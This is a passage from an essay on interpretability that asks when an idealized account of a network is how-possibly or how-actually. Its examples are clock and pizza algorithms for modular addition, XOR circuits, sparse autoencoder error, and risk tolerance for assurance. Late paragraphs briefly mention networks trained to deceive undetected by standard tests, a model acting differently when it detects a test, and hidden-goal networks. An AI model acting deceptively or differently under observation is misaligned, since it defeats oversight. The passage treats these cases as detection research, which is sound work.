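A less accurate account can be the better explanation only if its errors fall outside the target behaviour and it answers questions about changed conditions that the more accurate account leaves open. A table of the bracket network's exact attention on every training string has no errors, but it covers no other strings. The simplification that gives all the attention to one position gets the amounts slightly wrong, yet it explains why changing an open "(" to "[" changes the answer, in new arrangements as well as old ones. The brute-force proof has the same weakness as the table. It gives the exact accuracy of a network that picks the largest number, but doesn't explain why the network picks 63 over 60.

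The verdict on the simplified bracket network can change at depth fifteen. Friedman and colleagues found signs that the original network makes some of its mistakes on deep strings because some attention goes to other positions, even when the correct bracket gets the largest share. The simplification gives all the attention to one position, so it can't explain those mistakes.

The only advantage of the version with four directions is that it is easier to work with. People can plot four numbers and see clusters that they would miss in a longer list, which helps them form hypotheses. But it fails on new arrangements, where the complete head succeeds, and it does not predict the network better than the complete head does for any change to the input.

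## Deciding whether the account shows how the network could work or how it does

An account can predict a network's outputs on untried inputs and still describe a method the network doesn't use. Philosophers call such an account a how-possibly explanation, because it describes one way the behaviour could come about, whereas a how-actually explanation describes how it does. Small networks that add numbers are a good test case, since researchers have published several detailed but conflicting accounts of them.

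### What a how-possibly explanation achieves

William Dray, a philosopher of history, introduced how-possibly explanation in the 1950s as a distinct kind of explanation. It removes someone's reason for believing that an event could not have happened. It does not have to show what made the event happen.

Thomas Schelling's 1971 model shows how residential segregation could arise. As Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) describe in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Schelling placed two types of counter on a grid and moved a counter if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours were of its own type. Even such a mild preference can separate the two types. Many people had believed that segregation required strong prejudice or systematic discrimination. The model gave them a reason to doubt this, but it did not show how any real city became segregated.

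Carl Craver instead places accounts of mechanisms on a scale from how-possibly through how-plausibly to how-actually, and on a separate scale from a sketch with gaps to a complete description. On this view, a how-possibly account is an unfinished explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara use a similar continuum to judge whether language networks explain human language. They count a network as a how-actually explanation only if it matches people's behaviour on the same kind of input and corresponds, at a suitable level of abstraction, to what happens in the brain.

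Later philosophers disagree about whether how-possibly accounts are unfinished. Patrick Forber separates accounts of what an idealized process can produce in general from accounts of how it could have produced one particular outcome. Thomas Reydon replies that some how-possibly accounts are genuine explanations while others are only helpful hypotheses. Philippe Verreault-Julien holds that a how-possibly explanation is a claim that something is possible, which can be supported with evidence like any other claim. Alisa Bokulich argues that the same account may be how-actually when the behaviour is described abstractly and only how-possibly when it is described in finer detail.

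These views have different consequences for an idealized account of a network. On Craver's view, an account that is false about the parts that matter can't reach the how-actually end of the scale. Forber's distinction requires us to specify whether the account is about what a type of network can do or about one trained network. If Reydon is right, only some idealized accounts explain anything before more evidence arrives. On Verreault-Julien's view, a false account can support a true claim about what is possible. Bokulich's view suits networks best because it allows one account to be how-actually about the main cause and false about the rest. The ideal gas law, for example, is right about what causes pressure and wrong about the size of the molecules.

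### Adding on a circle

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Andrey Gromov mathematically derived weights that let a simple network perform this task. On their own, these weights are a how-possibly explanation. To show that a trained network works the same way, researchers must examine its internals.

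In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a one-layer network with four attention heads and 512 MLP units. They set p to 113 and trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorized those pairs, and after around 10,000 passes through them it also got nearly all the others right.

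On their account, the network first turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/p, and the whole number k, the frequency, says how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The network then combines the two numbers by the usual trigonometric identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

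Finally it gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum over several frequencies:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would hardly separate the right answer from the rest, because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or 0.998. This network uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer only 2.6, since no wrong answer is close to the right answer on all five circles.

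Nanda and colleagues gave four lines of evidence:

- Activity throughout the network rises and falls periodically as the inputs change.
- The weights from the MLP units to the scores fit ten wave patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with an error under 0.55 per cent.
- Sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 units.
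- Ablating any of the five frequencies in the scores made the network much worse, whereas ablating everything else cut its loss, the error that training reduces, by 70 per cent.

The ablations are evidence of how this network does work, not only of how it could, because they are interventions on the network itself. Removing the ten patterns from the units' activity and keeping the rest raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 for random guessing. The formula for the scores is still an idealization, because it explains only 95 per cent of their variation. It does the task slightly better than the network does, so the remaining 5 per cent hinders the task, but it is part of what the network computes.

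The evidence is thinner for the middle step, in which the network multiplies sines and cosines. The researchers found the products in the activity of the units and of two attention heads, but a good fit to a formula doesn't show how the network computes the values.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks with p = 59. They used the name "clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and described an alternative called the "pizza".

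The pizza algorithm also starts with two points on a circle, but it takes their midpoint instead of adding their angles. On a clock face with 0 at the top, 10 + 3, 11 + 2 and 0 + 1 all equal 1, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ordinary units can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

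For one frequency, the two algorithms give these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

(The pizza formula is approximate. In the simplest version it relies on |cos t| − |sin t| being close to cos 2t, which can be off by 0.17.)

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the clock face, that distance is 0.71 for 11 + 2 but 0.26 for 10 + 3. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides, so the algorithm gives the same output for 9 + 3 and 10 + 4. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p is an odd prime, but some are nearly opposite. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

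With enough circles, both algorithms get every answer right, so Zhong and colleagues needed measurements other than accuracy to tell them apart. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread over all pairs. A low value means that the score depends mostly on a − b, as the pizza formula implies. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect on a score of slightly moving a's point with the effect of slightly moving b's. The effects match in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the sum of the two points, but usually differ in the clock algorithm, which multiplies their coordinates.

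The researchers compared a network with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, which always draws equally on both numbers.

| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only one circle left | Falls to zero at certain values of a − b | Does not depend on a − b |
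| Accuracy with three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also isolates single circles in the constant-attention network and compares the network's scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A clock account would therefore show at best how this network could work, even though it would predict every answer correctly.

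Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with mixtures of the two types of attention. Mostly constant attention led to the pizza algorithm, and mostly ordinary attention led to the clock algorithm. The boundary between them was fairly sharp and moved as the networks got wider. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms, each on different circles. By the team's strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks had arranged the numbers in circles. Knowing the task and the type of network is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm a particular network has learned.

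### Doubts about the clock

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that trained networks don't use the clock at all. They looked at what each MLP unit receives before its threshold applies. In one-layer networks of both types, this is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed shifts that belong to the unit. If the two shifts are equal, the sum can be rewritten as

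2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

This contains the pizza's extra factor. The clock would need a unit to receive a wave in a + b, and adding a wave in a to a wave in b cannot produce one.

The shifts were nearly equal in networks with either type of attention. The researchers also downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza, and in each they plotted together the inputs to all the units that share a frequency. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in each network, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza account predicts, rather than the ring predicted by the clock account. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two types were much more like each other than like a third type, which simply adds the two numbers' representations. On a measure where 0 means identical, the distance between them was about 0.02,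 and each was about 0.1 from the third type. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is "theoretically plausible" but doesn't arise naturally.

The new evidence would turn part of Nanda and colleagues' celebrated how-actually account into a how-possibly one. It concerns what the units receive, so their ablation results, which concerned the frequencies and the final scores, still stand. But it casts doubt on the multiplication step, for which their evidence was weakest. A unit's threshold can produce products from a sum, much as squaring cos(wa) + cos(wb) gives a result that includes the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). The network could therefore produce the scores they described without attention multiplying anything.

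The two types of network can share a disc without being the same throughout. Zhong and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance of 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other. Distance irrelevance depends only on a network's scores, so the gap must come from some difference in how the networks compute them.

### One algorithm in more abstract terms

Another way to reconcile the accounts is to describe the algorithm less specifically. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) does this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. Several numbers fit each remainder, but only 10 fits both. In general, when p is a product of numbers and no two of them share a factor greater than 1, the remainders on division by each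 of them identify any number below p.

A prime p can't be split up like this, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups. Each unit responds to numbers that lie near one another on its circle. When p = 113, a number's nearest neighbours are 8 above and 8 below it at frequency k = 14, and 42 above and 42 below it at k = 35. Each frequency narrows the answer to a different group of neighbours, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all the groups. The clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out this plan.

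The description is abstract, but it has testable consequences. One is that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of p. The team proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

"Enough" means that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer scores higher than every other answer by more than δm, where m is also the highest possible score. For p = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. In clocks, pizzas and plain networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow logarithmically. When the team used 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that sort numbers into exact groups. Replacing the units with fitted waves also left accuracy at 100 per cent under many training conditions in networks with up to four layers, though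 deeper networks with attention needed waves in a + b as well.

This supports a how-actually reading of the abstract account, on Bokulich's terms. But the abstract account answers fewer questions. It explains why a network needs several frequencies, but not why a network cut down to one circle fails at particular values of a − b. The pizza account is needed to explain those failures. McCracken and colleagues also say they don't know why some networks use about p/2 frequencies and others only a handful, although they can produce the change by adding a layer or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers.

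### Networks that combine permutations

The same dispute arose over a harder task, combining permutations. A permutation rearranges a fixed set of items, and carrying out two in turn gives a third. Modular addition and combining permutations are both what mathematicians call group operations.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda extended the trigonometric account to such tasks in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). According to McCracken and colleagues, the three proposed that networks treat each permutation as a matrix and combine two permutations by simulating the product of their matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues (2024) trained networks on permutations under the same conditions, but found that their networks relied on cosets, which are sets of permutations that share a certain property. For example, all the permutations that move the first card in a pack to third place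 form a coset. The final positions of all the cards determine the whole permutation, so here too several overlapping sets can together give the answer.

A network could follow either account and get the same right answers. Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to unify the two accounts, and their compact proofs supported a more detailed explanation. McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and conjecture that every network trained on a group operation learns exact or approximate cosets. The evidence so far comes from two extremes, modular addition and permutations, and they haven't tested the many groups in between.

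### Counting the accounts that fit

In these disputes, researchers compared a few accounts that had already been proposed. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) instead searched for all the accounts that would pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

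They first ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right output every time. They then looked for ways to label the units in each of these circuits as logical operations, such as "and" and "or", so that every label agreed with the unit's activity and with the labels before it. They found 45,543 labellings that fitted, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

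The team also started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could implement them. One computes "A or B" and "not both", and outputs 1 if both hold. The other computes "B but not A" and "A but not B", and outputs 1 if either holds. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy in a combined total of 159 places. The alignments assigned values only to groups of units, so the problem arises even without the unrestricted non-linear alignments that can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

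More accounts fit the larger networks. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. The final layers of a larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 working circuits.

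These totals overstate how many serious rivals there are. A circuit and the same circuit with one harmless connection added count as two. The labels also inflate the totals because they force continuous activity into two values. For example, if a unit's activation is A + B, it is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible pairs of inputs. A threshold between 0 and 1 makes the unit an "or", and one between 1 and 2 makes it an "and". Reporting the actual values would give one account instead of two. XOR is also an unusually weak test of behaviour, because apart from added noise it has only four inputs, whereas a network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769. Even so, two different algorithms passed a test that is supposed to detect the mechanism, so passing it shows only that the network could be using that algorithm.

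### When several accounts survive

Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several accounts fit a network. Physicists use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities and make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any account that helps. This is reasonable as long as the accounts that fit have the same implications for everything that person will do with the network. The clock and pizza accounts predict the same answers from an intact network, but they would lead an engineer who planned to shrink the network by removing circles to different choices.

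Researchers can also add criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit. In these experiments, simplicity did not single out one account, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit justifies rejecting a different explanation. They are more hopeful about stricter causal tests, which would require an account to cover all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it excludes. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once also had fewer accounts, at least up to four operations. This suggests that accounts are less likely to fit by coincidence when a network has more to compute, although the networks tested were still small.

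A more cautious response is to claim only what all the surviving accounts share. In the A + B example, both labels imply that the unit's activity increases with the number of ones. In the modular addition networks, the clock and the pizza share the circles, the small set of frequencies and the search for the answer that fits them all. McCracken and colleagues defend roughly this account. One of Hu and colleagues' principles is to look for what stays constant across accounts. They mention that when researchers trained sparse autoencoders independently on the same network, individual features varied between autoencoders, but the spaces they occupied were reproducible.

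When there are only a few rival accounts and they are detailed, the safest course is to claim only what they have in common. Tens of thousands of rival accounts may share little more than the behaviour being explained, so researchers then need experiments for which the accounts predict different results.

### Experiments that tell the rivals apart

Hu and colleagues' other principles describe what such experiments have to establish. They distinguish information that a network represents from information it uses, a part's causal relevance from its role, and the roles of single parts from how those parts are organized. Overlooking any of these distinctions can lead a researcher to mistake a how-possibly account for a how-actually one.

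In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, six frequencies stood out in the representation of the numbers, but the later parts made significant use of only five. An account based on the representation alone would have included the sixth. Zhong and colleagues found a bigger gap of this kind in the pizza network. Three extra circles played no significant part in its final predictions, though they could be mistaken for a backup because they suited exactly the pairs on which its main circles did badly. The researchers suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and then fell out of use.

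An ablation can show that the network uses something without showing what for. Removing an important frequency harms both the clock and pizza algorithms, so the result doesn't distinguish between them. To identify a role, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the proposed operation and work out which effects should appear, where, and what should stay the same. Isolating a single circle allows such a test, because the pizza algorithm should then fail at particular values of a − b, while the clock algorithm should not fail there.

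Organization concerns how the roles depend on one another. In an experiment on mice described by Hu and colleagues, activity in both halves of the brain predicted the animal's next movement. Each half might maintain this activity independently, or the two might support each other. When the experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the animal had to move. Either half could therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

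The dispute about the clock is partly about organization, namely whether attention multiplies the two numbers' coordinates or passes their sum to the units. One test would be to fix a trained network's attention weights at their average values. Accuracy should collapse if attention does the multiplying and stay mostly intact if the units do it.

The dispute also depends on what each team measured. Zhong and colleagues compared scores and gradients and found two algorithms, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the units and found one. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to ask at every step how much a conclusion depends on the measurement. They also advise treating even the choice of what to study, such as single units or groups of units, as a hypothesis.

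Applied to the account by Nanda and colleagues, these distinctions give a different verdict for each claim.

| Claim about the network | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| It relies on five frequencies | Ablating any of them does harm; ablating the rest helps | How-actually |
| Its scores are sums of cosines of a + b − c | The formula explains 95% of the variation and can replace the scores | How-actually, as an approximation |
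| It multiplies sines and cosines on the way | Products fit the activity of most units | How-actually for the result, how-possibly for the steps that lead to it |
| Attention does part of the multiplying | Products fit two heads; similar networks seem to pass on sums | How-possibly |

Readers can rely on the claims about frequencies and scores, which later work has not overturned, to understand why the network answers 7 rather than 8. But the account may be wrong about what the attention heads do, so it isn't yet a reliable guide for changing them.

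## Setting how much error a purpose allows

How much error an account may contain depends on what people do with it and on what a mistake would cost them.

### Adequacy for a purpose

Wendy Parker, a philosopher who works on climate science, argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose rather than whether it is accurate in general. For example, a climate model might project the rise in average global temperature well enough for setting national targets but project rainfall in a single valley too poorly to be useful to a farmer. Sullivan starts from the same question when she evaluates explainers.

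On Parker's view, adequacy also depends on who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. A more accurate model can therefore be less adequate. An account with 10,000 features may match a network better than one with ten, but it won't help an engineer who has an hour to find a fault.

### Inductive risk

No amount of evidence makes a scientific claim certain, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of such mistakes inductive risk.

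Some simple arithmetic shows how steeply the demand can rise. Let P be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has the lower expected cost when

(1 − P) × A < P × R, which means P > A/(A + R)

If wrongly declaring a network safe is as bad as wrongly holding it back, we can declare it safe when the probability that it is safe is above 50 per cent. If the first mistake is a thousand times worse than the second, that probability has to exceed 99.9 per cent.

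Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to the people who would face the consequences of a mistake. Rudner had anticipated this objection, replying that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the claim that it is 0.9. Heather Douglas added in 2000 that the consequences of a mistake also matter for earlier choices, such as how to classify a borderline tissue sample in a cancer study. Researchers make a similar choice when they decide how large an effect an attention head must have to count as part of a circuit. Whether it is worse to set the threshold low and include heads that do nothing, or to set it high and leave out heads that matter, depends on how the explanation will be used.

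Jeffrey's advice still suits accounts of networks fairly well, because researchers may never meet some of the people who use their accounts. If researchers publish the inputs on which an account and the network disagree, each user can apply their own tolerance for error, which a single score of 87 per cent doesn't allow.

### Whether explanation depends on interests

If acceptable error depends on the consequences of the error, the same account might seem to explain a network to one person and not to another. Bas van Fraassen defended a view of this kind in 1980. He argued that an explanation answers a why-question, and that the context in which someone asks it determines which alternatives the fact is contrasted with and what kind of reason is relevant.

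People's interests determine which question they ask about a network. But once they have specified the output, the inputs, the alternative and the tolerance, whether an account answers that question no longer depends on their interests. Suppose a hospital uses a network to summarize patients' notes, and a sports website uses the same network to summarize match reports. Both have the same account of how the network chooses which sentences to keep, and the account is wrong on 1 per cent of texts of either kind. It explains the network's choices equally well in both places. The website can reasonably rely on it to predict what a summary will leave out, but the hospital probably can't, because a summary might leave out an allergy when the account predicted it would be kept.

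The distinction applies in the other direction too. An account can be useful, as a barometer is for predicting storms, without explaining anything.

### Four uses and their tolerances

Someone who wants a **general understanding** can tolerate exceptions and errors in magnitude, as long as the account identifies the right main cause. The induction-head account is inexact, but it still explains why the network ranks B above A. Average error over ordinary inputs is a suitable measure if it covers interventions as well as outputs. Under a worst-case measure, the account would be rejected because of one odd string.

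For **predicting behaviour on new inputs**, an explanation can have the mechanism wrong as long as its predictions are right. A low average error can mislead, though, if the tested inputs differ from the new ones. The user therefore needs the average error over the inputs they expect, with each error weighted by how serious it is. The explanation also has to beat simpler predictors, which the indirect-object circuit does not quite do.

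To **correct a fault**, an engineer has to know which part of the network to change and what else that part does. Errors about the rest of the network are harmless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, gives precision and generalizability as the priorities for editing a network's knowledge. An edit should remove the fault wherever it occurs and leave everything else unchanged. Engineers therefore need to measure both the edit's average effect on the fault and the worst damage anyone can find elsewhere. According to the survey, early editing methods substantially harmed networks' general abilities, though newer ones do much less damage. Engineers can test a repair directly, so a wrong account often leads only to a failed attempt. The harm is greater when a repair passes the tests and then stops working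 on unfamiliar inputs without warning.

**Assurance that a harmful behaviour is absent** is the most demanding use. An explanation may overstate the danger, since a false alarm only leads to more checks, but it must not miss a real case. If a single occurrence would be unacceptable, or if somebody may be searching for inputs that cause the behaviour, error should be measured as the worst case over every input the network could receive. Compact proofs use this kind of measure, but so far they work only for very small networks or single layers. If nobody is searching and each occurrence does limited harm, a very low rate may be acceptable, but an average over all behaviour is still the wrong measure.

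### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose an account matches a network on all but 10,000 of a million inputs, or 99 per cent. If the network does something harmful on ten of the million, all ten could be among those 10,000. An otherwise identical account that got all ten right would score 99.001 per cent, a difference no one would notice. To guarantee a match on even one of the ten, an account could disagree with the network on at most nine inputs, which means agreeing on at least 99.9991 per cent.

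This worry is justified because errors don't fall at random. If they did, the remainder would contain only 0.1 harmful cases on average, and the chance that it contained all ten would be about 1 in 10²⁰. But an account built from typical behaviour is likely to fail where the behaviour is untypical, and a rare harmful output is untypical by definition. The indirect-object circuit, for example, agrees with GPT-2 small on nearly all prompts but misses most of the network's mistakes.

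Testing the network itself on random inputs is a slow way to find rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs on ten in a million inputs, the chance that n tests all miss it is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

| Random inputs tested | Chance of missing the behaviour entirely |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% |

As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 requests would occur about 10,000 times in a service that handles a billion. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure, and even those would provide little evidence about inputs that an attacker chooses.

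Rare behaviours are also hard to monitor. On the same million inputs, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would catch nearly all ten harmful cases. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

If a mechanistic account identifies what triggers the behaviour, researchers can search for inputs that trigger it instead of waiting for one to turn up in a sample. Barez and colleagues cite networks that researchers had trained to behave deceptively in ways that standard tests failed to reveal. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues detected this behaviour from the networks' activations. One such detection is enough to show that a behaviour is present, but showing that it is absent requires an account with no relevant gaps.

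### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as the sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Like the transcoders in circuit tracing, it leaves an error, which researchers have measured in detail.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) investigated whether the error consists of features that the dictionary has not learned yet. They fitted a linear formula to predict the error from the activation in three open language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. The formula predicted about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent across autoencoders. A larger dictionary could probably learn some of this predictable part.

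The other half of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude. This held in the middle layers the team examined most closely, with the number of active features fixed. New autoencoders trained on this half found features that were less interpretable. Both halves worsened the network's predictions in proportion to their size. If the trend continues, enlarging the dictionary will never remove this second half. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces it but makes each explanation longer.

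Engels and colleagues also found that larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. A behaviour that depends on those tokens could therefore remain badly explained however large the autoencoder is.

The usual score can make the remainder look far too small. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language networks. Between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in activations lay along a single direction. It comes from a few enormous activations that draw attention to particular tokens and can be almost the same whatever the text says. An autoencoder reproduces this direction nearly perfectly, so that

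unexplained share overall ≈ share of variance outside the direction × unexplained share there

In Qwen-2.5-7B, about 0.11 per cent of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, and the autoencoder fails to explain 33 per cent of it. That is only 0.04 per cent of the total variance, so the autoencoder's score for variance explained is 99.96 per cent. Across the networks tested, standard autoencoders with 64 active features left between 12 and 33 per cent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. This cut the unexplained share in Qwen by a third, to roughly 22 per cent, but reduced it by less than 5 per cent in the other networks.

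A common way to choose features is to ablate each one and measure how much the network's performance drops, but this can mislead an engineer who is looking for something to repair. When Delisle and Tan retrained an autoencoder on GPT-2 from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Ablating a top feature does damage largely because several features had been cancelling one another's errors, and removing one upsets the balance. The engineer would therefore be adjusting an artefact of the explanation. Adding a small penalty on large feature activations reduced the problem, raising the share of top features that recurred from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

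An account can leave much of the variance unexplained and still capture most of a network's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split a network's representation of a concept into two components. The smaller held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it for the matching component of a second concept brought the second concept into the network's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else. The networks were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. An unexplained third of the variance could therefore contain almost everything of importance or almost nothing, and researchers have to intervene on it to find out.

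Autoencoders also seem especially likely to miss rare features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. The autoencoders explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features. Autoencoders are trained to reduce total error, and missing a feature that is active once in a million tokens adds hardly anything to it. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those of a real network, so the exact figures may not carry over. But in a real network, too, learning a rare feature does little to reduce total error, and a rare harmful behaviour may well depend on such a feature.

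### Networks that may have no short account

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that better tools will solve the problem. They regard large networks as complex systems, whose behaviour arises from a huge number of interactions. They think it may be impossible to compress a terabyte of weights into something a person can grasp without losing what matters. A long book holds about a megabyte of text, so a description that long would be a million times smaller than the network. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across the whole network, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules.

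Mazviita Chirimuuta gives a related warning about neuroscience in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024). Neuroscientists simplify their experiments as well as their models, for example by studying one reflex in isolation, and a simple model then fits the results. She argues that this fit doesn't show that the brain itself is simple, because the simplicity may come from the scientists' methods and their purposes for the model. The indirect-object rule is a clear example from research on neural networks, since it worked on a narrow set of prompts but failed on prompts that repeated both names.

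Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a more specific reason to expect complexity. They argue that language networks use many kinds of mechanism in parallel. Some are crude, such as memorized passages, statistics about which words follow which, and rules of thumb based on shallow correlations. Others are compact circuits that capture a general principle, but the crude mechanisms remain even after a network learns the principle.

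Parallel mechanisms affect the four uses differently. Suppose a network has five mechanisms, any one of which is enough to produce a harmful output, and each is active on a different fifth of the relevant inputs. An account of four of them explains 80 per cent of the cases, which is enough for a general understanding. But if an engineer disables those four and the fifth can replace them, the harmful output may be as frequent as before.

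How widely the objection applies is an empirical question. The short accounts of large networks given so far leave out a great deal, but nobody has shown that a more complete short account is impossible. One piece of evidence against the objection, which Beckmann and Queloz point out, is that networks usually become simpler, by measures such as description length, when they switch from memorizing to a general solution. But researchers have seen these switches mostly in tasks like modular addition, which a short rule can solve. Much of what a language network learns, such as the capitals of countries, follows no short rule, so a faithful account of it would have to be long.

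### Partial accounts and the pragmatic programme

One reply is to explain chosen behaviours instead of the whole network. Even if a network is too complicated to explain as a whole, there can be a short explanation of why it answers "Austin" to one question. Beckmann and Queloz's own advice, to ask which kinds of mechanism carry out a given task within a given network, fits this approach. The approach seems right for understanding and for many repairs. It doesn't help with assurance, because the claim that a behaviour never occurs covers every mechanism in the network, including those nobody chose to study.

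Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave a more radical reply in late 2025, when it announced a pragmatic programme for the field. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the team holds that researchers can make a large difference to safety without fully understanding a network. The team thinks they should choose tasks that are measurable today and likely to matter for future systems, and use whatever method works, even one that doesn't look inside the network.

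Barez and colleagues give two examples of work of this kind, neither of which required a full account of the network's mechanism. In one, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. They identified an associated activation pattern and suppressed it to see how the network behaved without it. In the other, researchers trained a network to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to discover it by different methods.

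Judging methods by usefulness has exposed some weaknesses. Shi and colleagues report a study of networks trained on chess games. The features of the best autoencoders scored 0.48 for tracking properties of the board, where 1 is perfect. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read one named property from the activations, scored 0.98. In other comparisons, autoencoders did worse than simpler methods at steering networks and at detecting concepts. Barez and colleagues add that instructions in the prompt often control a network better than interventions on its activations.

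Success at such a task shows what a method is good for. It is weaker evidence that the researchers have explained the network, because suppressing a pattern can change behaviour even if they are wrong about what it represents. The programme is a good guide for prediction and repair, where people can score the results. Assurance is harder to turn into a task. A team that finds a hidden goal shows that its method can find similar goals, but a goal that arises by accident in training may leave different traces.

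Defenders of what Leo Gao calls ambitious interpretability still aim at a complete account because, they argue, only full understanding can rule out hidden failures. Barez and colleagues rate this approach high for robustness to deception and low for scalability, and they rate the pragmatic approach medium for robustness and high for scalability. But the high robustness rating applies to a complete account, and Gao concedes that current tools fall far short of one.

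### From an explanation to a guarantee

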